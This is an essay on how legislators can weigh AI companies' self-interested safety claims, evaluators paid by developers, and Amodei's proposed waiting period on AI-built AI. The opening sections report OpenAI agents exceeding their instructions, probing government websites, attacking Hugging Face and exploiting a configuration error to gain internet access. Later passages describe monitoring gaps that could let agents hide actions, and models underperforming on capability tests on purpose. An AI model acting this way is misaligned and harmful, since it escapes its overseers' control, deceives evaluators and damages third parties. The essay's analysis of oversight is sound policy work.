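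OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This was the company's second pause in three months, the first having followed its agents' cyberattack on the start-up Hugging Face in July. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition it would judge for itself.

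Training resumed on 1 October, about six days later. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks the public knew about the pause but not that it had ended. Reuters also links the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Even a careless company would have stopped training after that, to fix the error before its models caused costly damage. Pausing for six days also sacrificed little. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's delay, which followed no incident by the company's own account.

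Outsiders can check more of what OpenAI did during its pause. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. A company that was only pretending to test would have been unlikely to find such a flaw, though the discovery doesn't prove that OpenAI's own systems are now safe.

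The only evidence for other repairs is OpenAI's own statement. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. OpenAI's decision to let outside groups look for weaknesses and publish some of their findings may be better evidence of its intentions than the pause is.

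### Statements against interest

American courts generally refuse to hear second-hand statements, but they admit some that went so far against the speaker's interest that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. The cheap-talk example supports a similar rule for advice. If the adviser wants a rule 0.1 more lenient than the danger justifies, the dividing point moves from 0.3 to 0.7, and the regulator responds with 0.35 or 0.85. When this adviser says "high", *t* is in the top 30% of the scale, compared with the top 70% when the adviser who wants strict rules says it. A warning about a model would therefore deserve more attention if it came from a venture investor than from a safety campaigner. The reverse would be true of a claim that the model is harmless.

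To use this rule, a regulator has to know whether a statement serves the adviser's interest. Amodei's footnote about making up part of the delay went against his interest, because it made the concession look smaller. His general admission that safety costs money is harder to classify. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes attract customers too. If so, part of what looks like sacrifice is spending on recruitment and marketing. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters in hiring.

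A regulator also learns less from a company's admission if the facts were going to come out anyway. Reuters reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. The disclosure is embarrassing, but many of those organisations could have found traces of the activity themselves. Condon notes that Transluce, a separate evaluator, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried to hack an Education Department website, and that OpenAI had not confirmed this.

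### Warnings that also advertise

A company's warning about its product's power can also advertise the product. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model and slowed the model down, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level. The designation means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That ability could also appeal to a bank that wants help testing its defences.

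The warning could still be true. OpenAI also accepted a delay and extra safeguards, which a company interested only in advertising would have avoided. But a regulator should give more weight to a company's claims about what it cannot control than to its claims about what its model can do. Claims about a model's abilities may attract customers and investors, whereas an admission that agents could have slipped past the company's own monitors would put off most buyers.

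Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that someone who has to say the same thing to two audiences can be more credible than someone who speaks to each in private. A developer would like customers to think its model is powerful and officials to think it is harmless. If every public claim about capability counted as evidence under the law, a developer that exaggerated for customers would face stricter duties. This check is weak at present because the state laws base their duties on compute and revenue, so exaggerating a model's capability adds almost nothing to a large developer's regulatory burden.

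### Advisers who want different things

A regulator can also set one interested adviser against another. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modeled a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. Hearing the second expert never helped when both wanted to push the decision in the same direction, but it always helped when they wanted to push it in opposite directions. In that case, letting them rebut each other could bring out everything they knew.

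*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, shows that two investigators paid to argue opposite sides can gather more evidence than a single neutral one. If a neutral investigator earns a reward only when a decision moves away from the status quo, then once she has found a good argument for a rule, she has no reason to look for one against it. The two would cancel out and she would earn nothing.

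In the argument over perplexity, each company had a reason to publish whatever helped its case, and within two weeks outsiders knew more about both companies' training than either had revealed before. Sacks is similarly useful to legislators because he has a strong incentive to find any small company that Amodei's proposals would hurt, and Amodei has a strong incentive to show that an exemption would protect it.

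Hearing from competing advisers doesn't help on questions where they share an interest. Suppose eight facts are relevant to a bill, of which three would help Anthropic, three would help OpenAI, and two would embarrass both. Legislators who hear from both companies will probably learn six. Hearing from Google and Meta as well will not reveal the other two if those facts embarrass every developer. Large developers compete over thresholds and measures, but they probably all prefer small fines, lenient liability rules and a public that trusts AI. Google and Amazon also own part of Anthropic, which narrows the disagreement further. An advocacy group may be no more independent if most of its money comes from one of the companies.

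Hearing from advisers with opposed interests also helps little if one side doesn't know the facts. Sacks can estimate what an audit would cost a start-up, but neither he nor OpenAI knows what Anthropic's unreleased models can do. Unless an outsider examines those models, Anthropic is a legislator's only informed adviser on that question, however many people testify.

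## Evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate

Under most of the companies' proposals, outside evaluators would examine the models. But a company usually chooses its evaluator, pays the fee, decides what the evaluator may see, and can hire a different one next year. An evaluator who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient, and so takes on part of the company's conflict of interest.

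Being paid by the company can bias even an honest evaluator. Testing a frontier model involves many judgment calls, such as whether to spend another week investigating an odd result. An evaluator hoping for a second contract may decide several of them in the client's favour without noticing. Companies can also look for lenient evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to become known for leniency. Refusing the fee solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator still needs the company's permission to access the model.

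### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make such examiners more honest comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required each highly polluting plant to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hired and paid.

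Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, 233 plants, for a new system with four changes:

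1. *Random assignment.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that one.
2. *Payment from a central pool.* The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. *Repeat checks.* Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

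The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of these plants. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in boiler smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

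Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Plant owners had reason to fear an honest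 report because the regulator punished serious violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them and 473 plants were too few to test them separately. Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This is weak evidence that the pay mattered, because the researchers did not randomise the timing and something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the rise.

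Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. An example with made-up figures shows why. Suppose an AI evaluator expects $10 million in future profit from each client, and a bad report carries a 30% chance of losing that client. Reporting a problem honestly then costs the evaluator $3 million on average. If it hides the problem and is exposed by a repeat check, it loses its licence and all its clients. With four clients, that loss would be $40 million, so honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above 7.5%. With one client, the loss would be only $10 million, so the chance would have to be above 30%.

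Repeating 20% of the tests, as in Gujarat, would therefore keep the first evaluator honest but not the second. If a regulator assigned evaluators, they could not lose a client over a bad report, and even a small chance of exposure would keep both honest. This matters for AI because there are so few frontier developers that a specialised evaluator may have only one or two large clients.

Repeat checks are harder in AI, however. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney by the same method. A second AI evaluator can likewise rerun a hacking test, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer could keep control of its next model. Paying them for accuracy might then only reward them for agreeing with each other.

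### Boeing's employees as the government's examiners

Amodei's preferred model, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shows the risk of delegating checks to the company being checked. The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA, and the agency delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to them.

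Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, described several cases in which employees representing the FAA knew about a safety problem and did not tell the agency. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay that Boeing judged could be catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

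Boeing's arrangement was more extreme than hiring an outside evaluator, and conflicts of interest do not fully explain the failure. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA engineers did not know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software. An independent examiner who relied on what Boeing chose to disclose might also have missed the danger, so examiners need good access to information as well as independence.

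Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees, but in December 2020 it required the agency to approve each of those employees and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work. A new AI agency would probably have to delegate too because, as in aviation, the companies employ most of the experts.

### Who would examine AI developers

The next table compares the main arrangements for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act's entries are for its top tier of developers.

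| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the evaluator sees and reports | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A yearly audit, from 2028 | The attorney general, who can seek fines |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from evaluators with a government licence | Continuing access, backed by fines; a report at least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce, who can block a model if the danger is present or impending |
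| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, from evaluators that certify themselves | The developer's models and practices, for catastrophic risk | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators, as Anthropic runs them | Anthropic chooses; it pays Accenture but not METR | Roughly an employee's access; METR publishes its conclusions, with some redactions | Anthropic |

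In all four, the developer chooses its own evaluator, as plants chose their own auditors under Gujarat's old system. The FRONTIER Act's licences improve on self-certification because an evaluator could lose its licence. But Gujarat's auditors could lose their certification too, and that threat had little effect while hardly anyone was checking their work. Licensing would work better if the government also repeated some of the tests.

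The self-certification in Anthropic's October draft bill was a step back from the company's own June 2026 framework. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would have required each developer to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, presumably other than the fee. It also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from picking the most lenient one. The Commerce Department would have struggled to rate evaluators without the power to set standards for them.

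Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors. A bank cannot send them away, but Anthropic could end its current arrangements. Amodei does want governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. Such a law would remove much of this difference if it also protected the evaluators from dismissal.

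### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The main reason to put evaluators inside a company is that testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging its successor. The danger may also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which an outsider cannot learn by testing the model alone. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would gain if companies followed this advice. But the July attack on Hugging Face supports Apollo's argument, since the problem arose well before the final model existed.

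Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better.

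Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude to them. Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, suggests that Accenture's size does little to protect it from depending on Anthropic, even though $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of its revenue. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's revenue, but was a hugely important client for the Houston office that audited it.

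METR, by contrast, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a large amount of free computing on their models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

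These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. The company could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

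In that second review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's willingness to disagree in public is encouraging. METR also lists a March 2026 exercise in which one of its staff found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. The arrangement would face a much harder test if METR found that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

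The blogger SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR refuses company money, which partly answers the objection about independence, and the commitments of about $71 million it raised in the six months to August 2026 should help it hire more staff. It still has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Karpf adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn much less may apply for them. Barring evaluators from joining the company for a year or two would reduce that temptation but make them harder to recruit.

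Readers also have to take much of METR's work on trust, because Anthropic removed so much evidence from METR's October assessment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants more of the evidence to be public. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and publish the results. That would push developers to make clearer claims, but methods for measuring loss of control would still be missing.

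OpenAI's version is more limited. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but thinks they have less than the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, though no law required Altman to keep that promise.

### Using the companies' money without letting them choose

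There is a good case for having companies pay their evaluators. Evaluations can start sooner this way. METR's staff were working at Anthropic about a month after Amodei's essay, while Illinois's audits are still more than a year away. Few people outside the companies can do this work, and public salaries cannot match what the companies offer. The United States has no public budget for evaluators inside every frontier developer, and taxpayers might reasonably object to paying to inspect some of the world's richest companies.

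These are all reasons to use the companies' money, but a company can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. One remedy is a pooled levy, in which each developer pays a share of its revenue into a fund and a public body hires the evaluators. If the developers had $100 billion in combined revenue, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year. The developers would lobby over the rate, and the public body could come under their influence, but no single company could cut off an evaluator's funding for criticising it.

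Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from, but only two or three organisations may be qualified to test for a particular AI danger. Assignment would still help if it prevented a developer from dropping an evaluator after a bad report. Changing evaluators often would be a mistake, because each one needs months to learn how a company works and becomes another target for anyone who wants the company's secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A fixed term of several years, during which the developer could not dismiss the evaluator, would probably work better.

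Public bodies such as the UK's AISI do not depend on developers' fees. They could repeat a random sample of private evaluators' tests, which would cost far less than doing all the testing themselves. But a public body that tests by agreement with the companies still needs their permission, and governments have their own interests, such as helping a national champion or punishing a company they dislike. Having several evaluators with different sources of funding would make it harder for a company or a government to suppress a bad result.

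Protecting evaluators' right to publish would help no matter who pays them. METR's current terms are a good start, and a law could also require that the government receive the full, unredacted report. It could also make developers explain why they replace an evaluator. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must already tell investors within four business days when they change auditors, and disclose any serious disagreements with the old one. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would place almost no burden on an honest developer and would make it much harder to dismiss a critical evaluator quietly.

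## Testing a proposal clause by clause

Good evaluators can tell legislators what a model does, but legislators still have to decide whether a particular clause is wise. A bill can contain one clause that protects the public and another that mostly protects its author, so it makes sense to judge them separately. Khan did this with OpenAI's blueprint, setting aside why the company had written it and asking what each provision would need to work. The eight questions below follow her method but also cover the author's stake.

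1. *What harm does the clause address, and by what steps?* Write out every step between the duty and the harm it is supposed to prevent, and look for gaps.
2. *Who pays, and who gains?* Work this out for the author, its closest competitor, a start-up and a foreign company, with numbers if possible.
3. *Would the clause have constrained its author last year?* If not, the author gives up nothing by proposing it, though it may still improve other companies' behaviour.
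4. *Who measures compliance?* Find out what they would need to see, and whether anyone knows how to measure it.
5. *Who can enforce it, and how fast?* Compare the time an order takes with the time the harm takes.
6. *What is missing?* Look for undefined terms, obvious alternatives, and anything that has to exist before the clause can work.
7. *Do people with the opposite stake, or none, propose the same thing?* If they agree on part of the clause, spend the time on the rest.
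8. *Can anyone undo it if it turns out to be wrong?* Ask the same about having no rule.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November 2026 outline is a good proposal to test with these questions because it is the most detailed plan available from the head of a frontier developer. It has five principles.

1. *Risk assessment.* A company would assess the risks of a new frontier model, including its alignment and security, each time it began training the model or using it internally. It would publicly disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.
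2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, as long as it followed a defined administrative process.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly an employee's access. The evaluators would judge whether its safety practices were adequate and check that they worked as described.
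4. *A speed limit on AI-built AI.* For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen this waiting period substantially.
5. *Pacing.* An agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

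Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. An agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent, which goes much further than the bill Anthropic was circulating in October. Amodei's choice of thresholds over a cap on computing power also affects who gains. A cap would directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, while thresholds would favour whichever company was best at proving its models safe, and Anthropic probably expects to be that company. But thresholds also give officials more room to punish a company they dislike, which Anthropic has particular reason to fear. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, makes this comparison and notes that a limit on computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies.

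The waiting period is the newest of the five ideas and contains the most numbers, so this section applies the full set of questions to it.

### What a wait would slow down

The waiting period addresses the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that nobody can test the results in time. In the extreme case, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

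A wait could give testers time to examine a new model before it did any research, and could prevent a model with a hidden fault from passing it on to its successor in the meantime. But a wait alone doesn't ensure testing, because a company could comply by leaving the model idle for 60 days. An earlier proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), avoids this by requiring the company to test the model for a minimum period and forbidding any other internal use until the period ends. Amodei's outline includes a duty to assess risks, which would partly fill the gap.

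During the wait, the company would continue research with its previous model. Suppose the next model takes 180 days to develop with the previous model's help, and the new model makes research *s* times as fast. Without a wait, development takes 180/*s* days. With a wait of *W* days, the company works at the old speed for *W* days and then at the new speed, so development takes *W* + (180 − *W*)/*s* days. The wait therefore delays the next model by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

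| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days |

A wait therefore delays progress very little while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, but by nearly the full length of the wait once each is far more useful. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage of such rules, since they slow progress most when it is fastest and most dangerous. It adds that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself give up little by accepting a wait, because if they are right it will hardly matter.

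### How long a delay

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposal. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He assumed the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. The figures are medians of wide distributions, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

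Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same forecasting model for a later milestone, artificial superintelligence. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, they found that the wait would postpone it by about four months. As in the example above, they attribute the modest effect to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result is consistent with Lifland's but adds little independent support, because any mistake in the shared forecasting model would affect both.

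Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, did a simpler calculation for Anthropic's own 14-day trial. If AI escapes human control after six more generations of Claude, six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days. He assumed that no progress happens during a wait, so 84 days is the longest delay they could cause. By the same method, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days. The forecasting model gives about a third of the lower figure, mainly because research continues during the waits.

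Amodei supplied a standard for judging these numbers in his September essay, where he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. But they modelled only the wait, and an agency that used the fifth principle aggressively could add a good deal more time.

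### Leader, follower and foreign rival

The waiting period would have constrained Anthropic last year, though not severely. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If all of that gain had come from one new model, Anthropic would have lost about 30 days to a 60-day wait, by the formula above. If it had come from three equal improvements, each subject to the wait, Anthropic would have lost about 37 days. Anthropic had no such wait until it announced its own trial, so this clause does more than turn the company's existing practice into law.

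The wait applies only to a model that is significantly more capable than some baseline, and the effect on competition depends on that baseline, which Amodei doesn't specify. It could be the same company's last model or the best model that any company has taken through a wait. Suppose the wait is 60 days, the leader finishes a model on day 0, and a close follower finishes an equally good one on day 45. A foreign company outside the law matches them on day 270. The table shows when each company could start using its model for research.

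| Developer | No rule | Wait if better than the company's own last model | Wait if better than any model that has completed a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Close follower | Day 45 | Day 105 | Day 60 |
| Foreign rival | Day 270 | Day 270 | Day 270 |

If regulators compare a model with its own predecessor, the leader keeps its 45-day advantage. If they compare it with the whole industry's models, the leader's model completes its wait on day 60. The follower's model is then no longer significantly better than the best cleared model, so both companies can start on the same day. A follower 90 days behind would not have to wait at all, which would cut the leader's advantage to 30 days. Anthropic and its closest competitors therefore have opposite interests in how this comparison is worded, which hardly anyone has discussed. Legislators should ask Amodei which comparison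 he intends, particularly because he has said his preferred version of pacing would help companies that are catching up.

Either version would cost a start-up almost nothing. According to Parekh, the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a wait involves little fixed cost. Sacks's complaint about small companies is fair for audits but weak here.

The foreign rival gains under both versions. In the example, the leader's head start in using the model for research falls from 270 days to 210. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Lifland is right about a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, it would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. The AI Futures Project expects that they would, because the American models they could distill or steal would be weaker.

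That argument is less convincing for this clause because the waiting period restricts research use, not release. An American company could sell a new model to the public on the day it finished training. A Chinese developer with access could then use the model in its AI research for 60 days while the company that made it could not. The AI Futures Project sees some benefit in a rule that leads companies to release models before using them internally, because society gets more time to respond. But a bill should at least say who may use a released model for AI research during the wait, and legislators should assume that foreign companies will ignore the rule. Amodei would pair his framework with tighter export controls, and Mowshowitz identifies three bills he supports for this purpose. Whether the wait is acceptable probably depends more on those bills than on whether it lasts 60 or 90 days.

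### Who decides what "significantly" means

A company that could itself decide whether a new model was significantly more capable would rarely have to wait. Even with an outside judge, the clause needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the law counted a gain of 10 points on some capability index as significant, and a company improved its model by 6 points at a time. The company would never have to wait if the judge compared each model with the one just before it. Using the last model to complete a wait as the baseline would close this gap, because the second step would bring the gain to 12 points and the rule would apply.

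The word "significantly" affects the estimates as well as the drafting. Lifland assumed that every small improvement would count, but the word implies that some won't. The more improvements the law exempts, the shorter the delay.

annawang uses the safer comparison, in which a family of models is covered as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. That wording still doesn't settle whether another company's model can be the last one. The developer would make the first judgment and pay a penalty if it later turned out to be wrong. Models below an absolute level of capability would be exempt, so that the rule did not catch harmless ones. The weakness is that a company may honestly fail to notice a new ability for months, and a court would have trouble distinguishing this from a convenient failure to look.

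A company could also train a model to do badly on the deciding test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which would bring out hidden skill, and by searching the company's training records for signs of deliberate underperformance. These checks would plausibly catch a crude attempt, but nobody has tried them against a large company with a strong reason to evade them.

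Reversing the presumption would be simpler. Every new frontier model would have to wait unless an outside evaluator confirmed that it was not a significant advance. Delay or uncertainty would then extend the wait, so the company would have a reason to help the evaluator finish quickly. Under OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, a developer could release its model whenever the government missed a deadline.

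The agency's power to lengthen the wait needs limits too. Khan warns that if an agency can keep revising its standards, the companies with the most technical expertise can keep influencing the revisions. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and give reasons for the final version. She notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves this process out. If Congress followed Amodei's wording and let an agency increase the wait substantially, it should require the same steps for any decision to shorten the wait, because companies would lobby for a shorter one.

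### Checking and enforcing the wait

Auditors would first need to know when the wait began. Developers save many versions of a model during training and may keep improving it after release, so "after training" has no obvious date. annawang proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the exact weights, and that the wait run from the day the auditor receives it. Any change to the weights produces a different code, so the company could not later substitute another version without the auditor noticing. The law would still have to say how much a company may change a model before the wait restarts. If it allows large changes, a company could submit the hash of an early version and continue training during the wait.

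Deciding what counts as research is harder. Amodei acknowledges that for years companies have used AI for mundane jobs, such as making calculations on chips more efficient and writing code to filter data. These jobs improve later models a little. The wait in Anthropic's own trial exempts safety and security work, but the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities. For a related rule, it suggests making companies publish the code and results of whatever they label as safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then pay for it and share the benefits with every competitor. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful.

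None of these proposals includes a convincing penalty. If a company used a new model on day 20, the results could be part of its next model before an investigator had read the logs, and no one could remove them cleanly. The $1 million fines in the state laws would not deter a company for which a few weeks' lead is worth far more. An agency could make the company restart the wait for the next model, which would take away roughly what it had gained. Embedded evaluators could report a breach within days if the law protected them from the company.

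The clause also needs an exception for emergencies, which Amodei's short outline does not describe. If a model were already causing damage and its developer had just trained a version that could stop the damage, nobody would want the new version to go unused. annawang would let an auditor permit the release of one named version for one incident. A public body would confirm or cancel the permission soon afterwards.

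### Critics who want more and critics who want none

People with no AI products to sell proposed this mechanism before Amodei did. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. On 11 November annawang, writing in a personal capacity, proposed a wait starting at about ten days and possibly rising to 90. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the idea to suit itself. There is much less agreement about how long the wait should be. Nine months is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei wants, so the length he proposes deserves more suspicion than the mechanism.

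Lifland, who wants a pause, still supports the wait. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is much more dismissive. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait alone. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. That conclusion follows only if stopping one company would delay the disaster, which it might not do if a less careful competitor took the lead.

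Jensen Huang of Nvidia is at the other extreme. He told CBS in September that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Someone who believed the risk was zero could still want a wait to prevent lesser disasters, but would accept a much shorter one. Huang's business gives him a reason to oppose limits on AI, but that reason is less obvious for a wait than for a cap on computing power, because developers could keep using their chips during a wait.

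The better objection from this side is that waiting would forgo benefits, such as the lives that earlier medicines would have saved. Amodei takes these benefits seriously and still wants to wait, but he doesn't estimate how much would be lost, and Congress should ask for that estimate.

A waiting period is at least easy to reverse. If it proved useless, Congress could repeal it and companies could use their newest models immediately, having lost a few weeks per model. But if AI research accelerated out of control without a waiting period, no later law could restore the lost time. That difference favours trying the clause, as long as the lead over foreign developers is long enough to absorb the delay.

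### Whether institutions can do this work

A legislator with two assistants cannot ask eight questions about every clause of every bill. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, so there may soon be many clauses to examine. Governments have tried several ways of organising this work.

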